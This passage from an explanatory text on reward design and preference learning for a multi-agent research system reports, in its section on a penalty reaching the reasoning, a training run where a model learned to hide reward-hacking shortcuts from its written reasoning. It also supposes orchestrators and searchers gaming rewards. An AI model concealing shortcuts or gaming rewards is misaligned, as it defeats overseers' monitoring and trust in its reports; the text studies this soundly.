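Even when rewards are on a common scale, a model may not follow the priorities set by their weights if one objective is much easier than another. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to keep its answers short within about 100 steps, but became less accurate during that time. Short answers are easy to produce on any problem, whereas a group of answers to a hard problem may all be wrong, in which case the model learns nothing from the correctness reward.

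With a 7-billion-parameter model, reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers on AIME, a set of competition problems, by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a cut to 0.25 produced a clear change.

A gate, which gives one reward only if another has reached a threshold, worked better. Here, an answer received the length reward only if it was also correct. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's results on AIME.

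| Training | Length reward | Correct answers | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | Always available | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Separate normalisation | Always available | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO | Only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Separate normalisation | Only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Without the gate, both methods made the model less accurate than it had been before training. Only the combination of a gate and separate normalisation improved accuracy, and it also cut over-long answers from 85.6% to 12.3%. The gate also made the effect of changing the weights more predictable, since lowering the length weight now steadily increased the share of long answers. The advantage of separate normalisation is less uniform than it appears in the table, because without the gate, GRPO gave the same 7-billion-parameter model slightly higher accuracy on two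 of the five mathematics benchmarks.

Gates can leave the policy with little to learn from. If only one report in a hundred passes the accuracy threshold, about 96% of groups of four contain no passing report, and the gated rewards provide no training signal in those groups. Starting with a lower threshold and raising it as the policy improves reduces this problem. A gate also makes flaws in the signal that controls it more harmful. If the searchers find a way to fool the accuracy check, they also gain access to the readability and completeness rewards.

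Some requirements call for hard constraints, which no gain elsewhere can offset. Withholding access can't enforce all of them, since a writer could still copy a private address from a public web page. In such cases, the designer can give every report that contains private data a fixed score below the worst score a permitted report can receive. A score of zero isn't low enough if a permitted report can score −1, because the policy would then score higher by leaking an address than by writing that report.

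A softer constraint limits how often a violation happens. The designer sets a limit, such as one leak per thousand reports, and the training program raises the penalty's weight when leaks exceed the limit and lowers it when they fall below. The designer doesn't have to guess the right weight, and training still gets some signal even when many reports fail. But this method controls only the average, so it suits a budget for search costs better than a rule about private data.

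For the research system, a weighted sum is reasonable for qualities that the owner would trade against each other, such as a little completeness for a lower cost, provided each score is normalised separately first. Readability should count only once a report is accurate enough, and any report containing private data should be rejected.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

A reward signal also has a scope, the text or actions it scores, and a mistake in the scope can do as much damage as a bad weight. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes such a mistake at Google. Many language models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read it to see whether a model is cheating. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning as well. The policy could then avoid the penalty either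 by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

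If the number of shortcuts increased by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who tracked only the wording of the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working well.

Google's comparison makes the cause fairly clear, because mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a similar run without access to the reasoning. The affected run was small and not part of any production model, so the figures don't measure how often Gemini 4 Argon conceals shortcuts. Google's stated policy, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, is to avoid training against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. thezvi suspects that indirect pressure on reasoning may be one cause of a wider decline in how well developers can monitor it.

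This mistake is easier to make in compound systems, because the text that one component writes for another mixes work with reasoning. Suppose the designer penalises searchers for unverified figures, and detects those figures by looking for phrases such as "could not confirm" in the notes. The searchers could learn to drop the phrase and keep the figure, so the checker would lose a warning it relied on. It would be safer for the designer to check the figures against their sources and leave honest warnings unpenalised.

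### Temporary rewards for an orchestrator

Some signals help the system learn but would distort its behaviour if they stayed in the reward. The orchestrator of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 is the best-documented example at large scale. Zhang sets out its reward, which has three terms:

$$r = r_{\text{perf}} + \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}$$

The first term scores the result of the task. The second rewards the orchestrator for running sub-agents in parallel, which can make a run faster. The third rewards it when sub-agents complete the work it assigned. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ start above zero and shrink to zero during training.

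The parallel term keeps the orchestrator from learning to do everything in sequence. An untrained orchestrator splits questions badly, so it might score 0.5 with one searcher and only 0.4 with five. Training on the result alone would encourage it to use one searcher, and it usually wouldn't try five often enough to get good at using them. A bonus of 0.2 for parallel work raises the score with five searchers to 0.6, so the orchestrator keeps practising with them.

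But the planner could hack that bonus by starting dozens of searchers with no useful work to do. The completion term reduces the incentive to do this, because a sub-agent has to finish an assigned task before it earns any reward. It doesn't fully solve the problem, because the planner could still ask twenty searchers for today's date, and all twenty would finish.

This is why the two weights have to fall to zero. By then, a planner that has learned to split questions well might score 0.7 with five searchers and 0.5 with one, so it no longer needs a bonus to choose five. When one searcher can answer a question just as well, the planner gets no reward for starting four more. However, if the weights fall before the planner has learned to split questions, it may go back to using one searcher. If they fall too late, little training remains to remove wasteful habits.

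Results from another test, *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), suggest that parallel work would make a poor permanent objective. *SwarmBench* compared ten models as orchestrators, measuring how many sub-agents ran at once on average and how much time this saved over running them in sequence. Kimi K2.5 ran the most at once, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved at least as much time with slightly fewer, and Gemini 3 Flash saved the most with a moderate number. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the orchestrator arranges the work, including whether it avoids waiting and repetition.

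Their comparison doesn't show that the parallel term taught Kimi K2.5 to run too many sub-agents. All ten models worked in the researchers' own framework, which barred the orchestrator from using tools itself, and another model, Qwen3.5, also ran many sub-agents at once. Still, a designer who wants speed would do better to reward the time saved, or set a time limit for each run, than to reward the number of sub-agents. Once Kimi's two extra weights reach zero, the formula no longer rewards speed, so an owner who wants fast reports has to build speed into the task score or the run limits.

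## Learning preferences from more data and more people

The research system's reward models for accuracy, completeness and readability depend on the comparisons used to train them. The owner can pay for more comparisons, train a larger model or recruit more raters. More data and larger models help a reward model spot errors, but they help much less with questions where people want different things.

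### What improves with scale

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained reward models on votes from public forums to test how much size alone could improve them. They paired replies to the same post and treated the reply with more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) as the preferred one. In a trial with 800,000 pairs from each forum, models trained on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, outperformed those trained on Reddit or Quora on all five benchmarks. The main runs therefore used about 15 million StackExchange pairs to train models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters.

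The team then measured the pairwise loss on 12 test sets from other sources. The effect of more training data depended on the kind of test.

| Kind of test | What the model compares | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive features | A good answer and a fluent one that is off topic, incomplete or contains a planted error | Steady improvement at all three sizes |
| Objective questions | Right and wrong answers in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and following instructions | None at 1.5 billion parameters, mixed at 7 billion, improvement on all six test sets at 72 billion |
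| Subjective preferences | Answers that chatbot users, trained annotators or GPT-4 had compared | No improvement at any size |

For deceptive features, the loss followed a power law, meaning that each doubling of the data cut the loss by about the same percentage. On objective questions, the 7-billion-parameter model improved on two test sets but got worse on some of the harder ones. On subjective preferences, it did about as well as the model ten times its size.

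Wang and colleagues suspect that style explains part of the flat result. Early in training, their model was right on 82% of the forum pairs in which the longer reply had won, but on only 57% of those in which the shorter one had won. Accuracy then rose slowly on the shorter-reply pairs and held steady on the others, so the model was learning to rely less on length. Chatbot users and GPT-4 often favour longer answers, so a model that relies less on length will disagree with them more. When the team corrected for length and formatting, the largest model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on the human test sets. But more training data still didn't help, and the correction made little difference to the results on the trained annotators' choices, so style can't be the whole explanation.

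Disagreement among raters probably matters too. If 60% of raters prefer one answer, the best possible prediction is 60%. That prediction has an average loss of 0.67, which no amount of data can lower. A model that predicts 90% still picks the majority's answer, but its average loss is 0.98. A flat or rising loss can therefore come from overconfidence as well as from worse choices.

Forum votes were still a useful starting point for training on other preferences. With 7,000 comparisons from trained annotators, starting from the 72-billion-parameter forum model raised accuracy on chatbot users' choices from 64.8% to 66.7%, and on telling correct code from incorrect code from 70.5% to 78.8%. With 800,000 comparisons from another collection, the gains shrank to 0.8 and 0.1 percentage points. Wang and colleagues conclude that progress on subjective questions depends more on better annotation and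 better models of preference than on more forum data. The number of comparisons also limits how much optimisation can improve a system's true quality, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) fits a law to this relationship.

### Curating comparisons

Better annotation is expensive, so Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used a modest amount of human annotation to guide much more annotation by AI. They gathered 40 million comparisons from public datasets. In the first stage, people checked a small set under a strict protocol, and language models labelled more pairs using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. The team trained a reward model on the AI labels, tested it against the human labels, and looked for new pairs like those it got wrong. After eight rounds they had about a million pairs. In the second stage, AI judges and reward models filtered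 the remaining millions of pairs without further human help.

The process left 26 million pairs. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on them averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. In tests on an early version of the data, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the starting model, whereas a model training on the curated mixture passed the previous best after about 290,000 pairs.

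The curated data also helped with subjective preferences. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, the new model correctly predicted users' choices 77.3% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the 70-billion-parameter model. Arena choices were among the subjective tests on which WorldPM had stopped improving, so its plateau there doesn't mean reward models have reached a limit on subjective questions. Curation may not explain the whole difference, though, since public preference datasets resemble chatbot conversations more closely than forum votes do.

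A more recent method keeps all the comparisons but gives them different weights. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) start with a small set of trusted comparisons. They calculate how a slight change in the weight of each training example would affect the finished model's loss on the trusted set, then raise the weights of examples that reduce this loss and lower the weights of those that increase it. With about 155,000 Arena comparisons for training and a trusted set from science, mathematics and coding, this cut the loss on new technical comparisons from 0.663 to 0.557. A model that always predicts 50% has a loss of 0.693. Weights learned with a model of half a billion parameters also improved models of up to 7 billion, which reduces the compute needed to learn them.

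The trusted set determines whose judgment counts. If the owner of the research system collects it from experts who like detailed reports, the method will probably give less weight to readers who like short ones, as it does to spam.

### When a slight majority outvotes a strong minority

Raters can disagree because one of them made a mistake, but *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that disagreement can also reflect an ambiguous question or different values. Suppose 51% of raters slightly prefer a short report on bus use, while 49% strongly prefer a detailed one because they need to check the sources. The short report wins 51% of the comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a score 0.04 higher. The choices would be exactly the same if the 51% felt strongly and the 49% only slightly, so no training method can recover the strength of the preferences from these choices alone.

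GRPO's normalisation can magnify a small difference in reward. If two short reports each score 0.04 higher than two detailed reports that are otherwise equal, normalising within this group of four gives the short reports an advantage of +1 and the detailed ones −1.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study this problem in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. In their example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly well-off students. Most prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the chatbot mentions it less. The majority saves a little time, but poorer students miss information they need to pay for college.

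They prove that ordinary preference learning ranks outputs by their Borda count, the average probability that an output beats each of the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs and a model flexible enough to give any output any score. The ranking of two reports can therefore depend on a third. Suppose raters also see a bare table of figures. The 51% rank the short report first, the detailed one second and the table last, while the 49% rank the detailed report first, the table second and the short report last. The short report wins 51% of its comparisons, but the detailed report now wins 74.5%, because everyone prefers it to the table. Adding the table thus moves the detailed report above the short one, even though nobody ranks the table first.

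Ordinary noise does much less harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if hidden context adds the same kind of random error to every output, the learned ranking normally matches the average of people's true preferences. The ranking can depart from that average when people disagree much more about some outputs than others, for example because of a report's length.

### Remedies and their costs

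A distributional preference model predicts a range of scores for each output. Siththaranjan and colleagues built one version that predicts a mean and a standard deviation, and another that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores. They trained both on a dataset in which raters had judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without labeling which criterion applied. In the first version, differences between the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when it was trained on the helpfulness data alone and 77% on the harmlessness data alone, but only 53% on both. A developer can treat a drop like that as a warning that the raters were applying different standards.

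The developer can then favour outputs that score acceptably even near the bottom of their range. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on prompts written to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1% of cases. For the version with a fixed list of scores, this fell to 13.4% when the researchers used the 1st percentile of each range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. However, this rule gives small groups a lot of power. The research system could reject a report that 98% of readers like because the other 2% strongly dislike it.

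Distributional models can't recover the missing strengths either. In the version that predicts means and standard deviations, multiplying them all by ten leaves the predicted choices unchanged. More generally, comparisons alone don't determine such models. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses this by adding coarse labels, such as good, normal or bad, for individual answers. Existing datasets rarely have these labels, so the method gets them from other reward models or AI judges, whose biases then enter the data.

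Another remedy is to learn a separate reward for each group or person. Training a full model for each rater would take far too much data, so *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) fits a few shared reward functions and gives each rater a set of weights on them. With five shared functions, each new rater requires only five weights. The dataset must record who made each choice, which raises privacy concerns, and must include enough choices from each person. Personal preferences are also difficult to predict. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on pairs of answers that are equally good in general, only one of which meets a particular user's needs, and finds that even the best models make many errors.

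Personal rewards work well if each reader gets a separate report. If the city publishes one report for everyone, the owner still has to choose how to combine their preferences, and an explicit rule at least makes that choice visible. Suppose the owner could measure how many points each report is worth to each group, and the writer could also produce a short summary with the full sources attached.

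| Report | Value to the 51% | Value to the 49% | Average value | Value to the worse-off group | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 0 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Detailed | 0 | 10 | 4.90 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Summary with sources | 0.8 | 8 | 4.33 | 0.8 | 0.50 |

Ordinary preference learning favors the short report, choosing the highest average favors the detailed one, and a rule that protects the worse-off group favors the summary with sources. Averaging requires the owner to compare one person's points with another's, and raters can gain influence by exaggerating. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count also rewards raters who misreport their preferences. Protecting the worse-off group makes exaggeration less useful, but it can give up large benefits for many people to secure a small one for a few.

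Asking raters how strong their preferences are is better than having an AI estimate it. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes a dataset in which GPT-4o estimated how much better each preferred answer was, so that clearer wins could count for more in training. Those estimates reflect GPT-4o's view of the gap in quality, which may have little to do with how much a reader needs the sources. The owner of the research system could instead ask raters whether they could have used the report they rejected. A reader who needs sources would say no to the short report, while one who finds the detailed report a little long would say yes to it.

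### Cheaper labels

AI judges can label comparisons far more cheaply than people. In *GRAM-R²* (2025), a reward model labels its own training data. It predicts preferences for unlabelled pairs, a second model writes reasons for those preferences, and the reward model trains on the results. This can continue as long as there are pairs to label, but nothing in the loop corrects an error that both models share.

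So far, AI labels have worked best alongside human ones. When Liu and colleagues let AI judges filter the data alone in the first round of the Skywork project, the reward model's average score rose by only 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3 points over the starting model. Those judges are now out of date, but Driss and colleagues found a similar pattern in October 2026 with labels from Gemini 3 Flash, a newer Google model. A reward model trained on 45,000 human labels beat one trained on 110,000 AI labels, and combining the two sets was no better than using the human labels alone. With a learned weight for each example, the combination beat either source. For the research system, this supports using AI labels for volume and human labels to decide which AI labels to trust.

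A simpler check is to discard AI labels that conflict with human ones. *RightDiff* (2026) trains judges that reason before scoring. A large model lists the differences between two answers and decides which is better, and the researchers discard its output if the decision contradicts the dataset's label or if it quotes text that isn't in the answers. This removes many AI mistakes, but it also removes cases where the AI is right and the original label is wrong.

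Some preference labels can be produced without a judge. *CodeScaler* (2026) labels programs that pass every test as better than programs that fail any, although weak tests make these labels unreliable. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) cites work by Fan and colleagues that treats the real continuation of a web page as better than continuations taken from other pages. This teaches a model to recognise text that fits the page, but would barely help it distinguish between two plausible reports on bus use.

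Ordinary conversations can also provide labels. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge from users' next messages how satisfied they were with the previous answer. In a sample of 10,000 exchanges, 82% of these messages contained no clear feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. The full dataset had 186,000 labelled answers after filtering. With the same amount of data, reward models learned more when the data came from ten times as many users. The test mostly covered correctness and safety, so it shows that a wider group gives more reliable feedback, but not that the resulting reward suits everyone in the group.

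Users often complained when a chatbot correctly refused a harmful request, which led to wrong labels in the data. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 such cases, about 0.3% of the data. Without this correction, their smaller model's accuracy at recognising proper refusals fell from 90.4% to 28.5%.

### Choosing pairs and training raters

Choosing pairs carefully can make each human label more informative. A label that the model already predicts with 95% confidence provides only about 0.29 bits of information on average, compared with one bit at 50%. In the Skywork project, Liu and colleagues retrieved new pairs similar to those they had already checked. They retrieved eight for each checked pair the reward model got wrong, four for a pair it got right with 60% confidence, and one for a pair it got right with 90% confidence. However, the model may be unsure because raters disagree, in which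 case more labels will only confirm the disagreement. The owner should therefore have several people label a sample of the same pairs before buying many more like them.

Raters also produce better labels when they have more guidance and tools. In another Skywork test, the reward model gained 0.4 points when raters saw only the conversation and two answers. The gain rose to 1.1 points when they also had guidelines for each question, and to 3.2 points with the full protocol, which let them use search engines and other tools. For the research system, one rater who can open the sources may well be as useful as several who can't.

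The question put to raters matters more in long tasks, because people can judge part of a run in different ways. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could get raters to judge more as a training method assumes they do. They used a simple game in which a vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 per coin and earns 50 for reaching its goal. Suppose one path makes five moves away from the goal and collects three coins, while another makes five moves straight towards it. A rater who adds up the points so far prefers the first path (−2 versus −5), while one who looks for good decisions prefers the second.

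Most reward learning assumes that raters add up the points, but they may instead judge the quality of the decisions. In one study, researchers taught all the raters a game's scoring so they could check how well each assumption predicted people's choices. Showing raters either the points or a measure of decision quality moved their choices towards the one they saw, with about 40 people per condition. Displaying this information isn't possible in real work, where nobody knows the true reward. Training people to apply one of the two standards also moved their choices towards that standard, with ten people per condition.

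The effect was less reliable when people trained on one game and then judged another. Training still moved them towards adding up the points, but not towards judging decisions. The researchers suspect fatigue, since those raters reported more trouble concentrating. Untrained raters already tended to judge decisions, which also left less room for change. Just asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" had a small but statistically significant effect, while asking which path reflected better decision-making had no clear effect. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to encourage one standard significantly shifted people towards another.

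Rewards learned from the altered choices usually led to better play, but training people to add up the points made their choices fit the assumption better and still produced a worse reward. These results come from small groups judging a simple game. The distinction mostly disappears when raters compare single chatbot replies, but it could matter for the research system if raters compare unfinished runs. A searcher that has used twenty calls to get into an official archive may have less in its notes than one that copied a figure from a blog, so the owner should tell raters whether to judge the notes so far or the decisions behind them.

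### Why final reports reveal little about rare combinations

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that the source of preference labels determines which distinctions a reward model can learn. In a compound system, labels on final reports cover common differences well and rare combinations of component behaviour badly. Suppose each of the eight components has ten equally common ways of doing its job, and the owner buys 10,000 comparisons, which cover 20,000 reports. A given combination of behaviours from two components will appear in about 200 reports, one from three components in about 20, and one from four in about two. All eight components together have 100 million possible combinations, so almost all of these will be missing from the labelled reports.

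The error in the bus report depended on three components. One searcher counted boardings, another counted journeys, and the checker didn't compare the units. If one rater in four notices the problem in those 20 reports and the others choose at random, the sound report will win about 12.5 of the 20 comparisons. Chance alone would give 10, with a standard deviation of about 2.2, so the reward model has almost nothing to learn from. Raising the expected difference to two standard deviations would take about 64 flawed reports, which means collecting about 32,000 comparisons overall. Those figures are for a single combination that someone already knows to look for. Real reports also differ in length, style and many other ways that raters notice more easily.

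Training can then make a rare combination common. If mismatched figures tend to produce a striking finding, and the reward model scores striking findings highly, the policy will learn to produce more mismatched figures, while the original comparisons will still contain only about 20 examples of them.

A developer can create the missing comparisons. Part of *RightDiff*'s training data pairs working programs with copies that contain planted bugs, and comments that would reveal the bugs were removed. The owner of the research system could similarly take a sound report, replace one searcher's count of journeys with a count of boardings, and rerun the later components. The owner knows which version is better, so no rater has to notice the error. WorldPM's steady improvement on planted errors suggests that reward models can learn this kind of distinction. But the method covers only the combinations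 that someone thinks of. The reward model also needs to see the searchers' notes, because a report that says only that bus use fell from 12 million to 10 million gives no sign that the two figures count different things.

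## Deciding how far to optimise against a learned reward

Once the owner has trained a reward model on raters' comparisons, they have to decide how hard to optimise the research system against it. They do this by setting a KL budget, so they need to know how many nats a given set of comparisons can support.

### How true quality rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a large reward model in place of human raters. This gold model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels, optimised answers against the proxies, and checked how the gold model scored the results.

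The gold score rose at first and then fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the curves for best-of-N selection and for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

α reflects the initial gain and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. If α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-N, the gold score is 0.8 after 1 nat and 1.2 after 4 nats. It peaks at 1.25 after 6.25 nats and falls back to 0 after 25. A developer who stopped at 4 nats would still get 96% of the possible gain, so stopping somewhat early loses little of it.

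Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons. Overoptimisation can therefore occur even without a separate reward model.

Random error alone can't explain the fall in gold reward. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, the gold reward would keep rising, on average half as fast as the proxy. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to outputs that differ from the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy that has learned to prefer longer answers may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

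Larger proxies reached higher peaks. More comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. But α and β didn't follow a clear trend as the amount of data changed, so developers couldn't derive a rule from these results for setting a KL budget based on the number of comparisons.

### A ceiling set by the data

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed such a rule in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their model starts with a huge list of possible outputs, whose true values come independently from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each output has a probability *p* of being relevant to a given question. Raters compare *M* pairs, and nobody uses knowledge of the outputs' values or of the future question to choose the pairs. A policy then uses the comparisons to pick a relevant output, while staying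 on average within *K* nats of a base policy that knows nothing about the values. Its average gain over the base policy, Δ, has a ceiling:

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof handles the KL budget and the data separately. For the KL budget, it uses a general inequality. The average of any quantity *f* under a new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under the old policy. Let *f* be $t(R-\mu)$, where *R* is the value of the chosen output and *t* is any positive number. Because the base policy ignores the values, the logarithm is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing the inequality by *t* gives:

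$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest when *t* is $\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$. Both terms then equal $\sigma\sqrt{K/2}$, and their sum is $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The proof bounds the benefit of the data by counting outputs. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different outputs and give no information about the rest, so choosing one of the rest gains nothing on average. At most about 2*pM* of the compared outputs will be relevant to the question. Even with their exact values, a policy could do no better than choose the best of them, or an average output if all of them were worse.

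The exponential of a maximum is no larger than the sum of the exponentials, so if *Z* is the gain from that best choice, the average of $e^{tZ}$ is at most $(1+2pM)e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$, where the 1 accounts for the fallback. Taking logarithms and dividing by *t* gives the same expression as before, with log(1 + 2*pM*) in place of *K*. The same step gives the second limit.

If *p* is 0.01 and the owner has 300,000 comparisons, then 2*pM* is 6,000, the data support at most about 8.7 nats, and the ceiling is 4.17σ. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit to 11.0 nats but raise the ceiling by only about 12%, to 4.69σ.

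These figures are ceilings, and the owner may achieve much less. To show that the ceiling has roughly the right form, Aouad and colleagues describe a scheme in which raters compare every pair within a small set of outputs. With 300,000 comparisons, the set can contain 774 outputs, of which about eight will be relevant to a given question. Picking the best of those eight gains about 1.4σ on average, a third of the ceiling. The gap narrows to a factor of √2 only when the dataset and the KL budget are both very large.

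The ceiling also doesn't predict a decline. In the proof, the proxy assigns the average score μ to any output that nobody compared, so further optimisation stops helping but does no harm on average. A real reward model guesses the value of unfamiliar outputs, and optimisation favours the outputs with the highest guesses. Gao's curves include the damage from those guesses, which the ceiling leaves out.

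### How well the law fits

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They collected 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and paired them to make 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons and used each one to select among N answers to new prompts, with N up to 8,192. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any N.

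When the labels always matched the gold model's ranking, a curve based on √(log *M*) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. For the smallest proxy it explained 99.2%, compared with 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for *M*. The relationship also held when the researchers replaced best-of-N with a gradual reweighting of the same answers towards high scores. When about a third of the labels contradicted the gold ranking, the curve explained less of the variation, between 94.7% and 96.3%.

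This is strong evidence that returns from more data diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. A curve based on log *M*, without the square root, explained 99.0% for the smallest proxy and did slightly better than √(log *M*) when that proxy's labels were noisy. The tests also increased the data only by adding prompts, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest, always with 300 comparisons each. The results therefore don't show what happens when an owner buys more comparisons on the same prompts.

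The gold rewards also didn't quite follow the bell curves that the theory assumes. They were skewed towards low values on all four prompts that the researchers examined. The law still held, but nobody has yet tested it with human preferences or by training a policy's weights.

### Several components, one budget

Aouad and colleagues consider a single policy, but a standard property of KL divergence extends the calculation to a compound system. If components act in sequence, the chain rule gives the divergence of the whole run:

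$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i \mathbb{E}_P\big[D_{KL}\big(P(y_i \mid y_{<i})\,\|\,Q(y_i \mid y_{<i})\big)\big]$$

Here $y_i$ is the output of component *i*, and $y_{<i}$ is everything produced before it. The total divergence is the sum of the components' divergences, each measured on the inputs that component actually receives. Searchers that work in parallel from the same plan also each add to the sum.

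Best-of-N selection makes the sum easy to estimate. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the method uses at most log N − (N − 1)/N nats, a formula that earlier work had treated as exact. The true figure can be far lower when there are few possible outputs. A component that chooses between two equally likely options can't use more than 0.69 nats, however large N is. For long texts, where no single output is likely, the formula is close to exact as long as N isn't too large.

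When N is 64, the limit is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats. The table applies the formula to different ways of selecting outputs in the research system.

| Selection | Most KL it can use |
|---|---|
| Best of 64 complete reports | 3.2 nats |
| Best of 64 at each of four components | 12.7 nats |
| Best of 64 at each of eight components | 25.4 nats |
| Best of 6 at each of eight components | 7.7 nats |
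| Better of two at each of 53 components | 10.2 nats |

Under these assumptions, 300,000 comparisons support 8.7 nats, so four components that each take the best of 64 outputs can exceed the limit. With fifty searching components instead of five, the system can exceed it even if each component only picks the better of two outputs.

Selecting at each component also makes over-optimisation cheap, so cost no longer protects against it. Selecting from 64 candidates at each of four components uses 12.7 nats but requires only 256 partial outputs. An owner who selected among complete reports would need nearly 900,000 of them to use as much, and would probably run out of money long before using up the optimisation budget.

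The calculation assumes that one reward model, trained on comparisons of complete outputs, guides every choice. If each component has its own reward model and comparisons, each limit must be calculated separately. The value of *p* is also a guess, and changing it by a factor of ten moves the limit by about 2.3 nats. The theory treats outputs as unrelated, whereas a real reward model can generalise from one report to similar ones. The owner can use the 8.7 nats to see how quickly components use up a shared budget, but should not treat it as a safe setting.

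The figure is especially unsuitable as a stopping point for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-N for a similar improvement. Best-of-N searches close to the starting policy, whereas each step of reinforcement learning changes the policy from the previous step. They advise against using KL to compare the two methods, partly because some changes to a policy, such as a component's new turn of phrase, can increase KL without affecting the proxy or the gold reward.

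### Penalties and early stopping

The reward model scores the finished output, but the usual KL penalty applies to each token, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The penalty is β times the difference between the new and old policies' log-probabilities for that token. In a compound system, the developer can add up these differences separately for each component to see which one has moved furthest from its old policy.

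Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked much like early stopping. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably change the gold score. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. A penalty is still convenient because it applies throughout training, while early stopping requires someone to notice when quality has peaked.

The proxy score usually keeps rising after the actual quality peaks, so it can't show where to stop. For the research system, the owner could select the best of 2, 4, 8 and 16 complete reports and have people who can open the sources compare each winner with an unselected report. When their preference for the winners stops growing, choosing from more reports is no longer worth the extra computation. Their judgments have to stay out of the reward model's training data, or the check will share the model's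 mistakes.

Neither control corrects errors in the reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the KL penalty as a last resort that limits the damage from a flawed proxy. It also cites successful training runs without any KL penalty, including one that used rule-based rewards for reasoning problems. A verifier that can check an answer leaves less room for error than a learned score, so training against it can move the model further from its starting point. In the research system, this applies to the cost measurement but not to the learned accuracy score.

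### Ensembles of reward models

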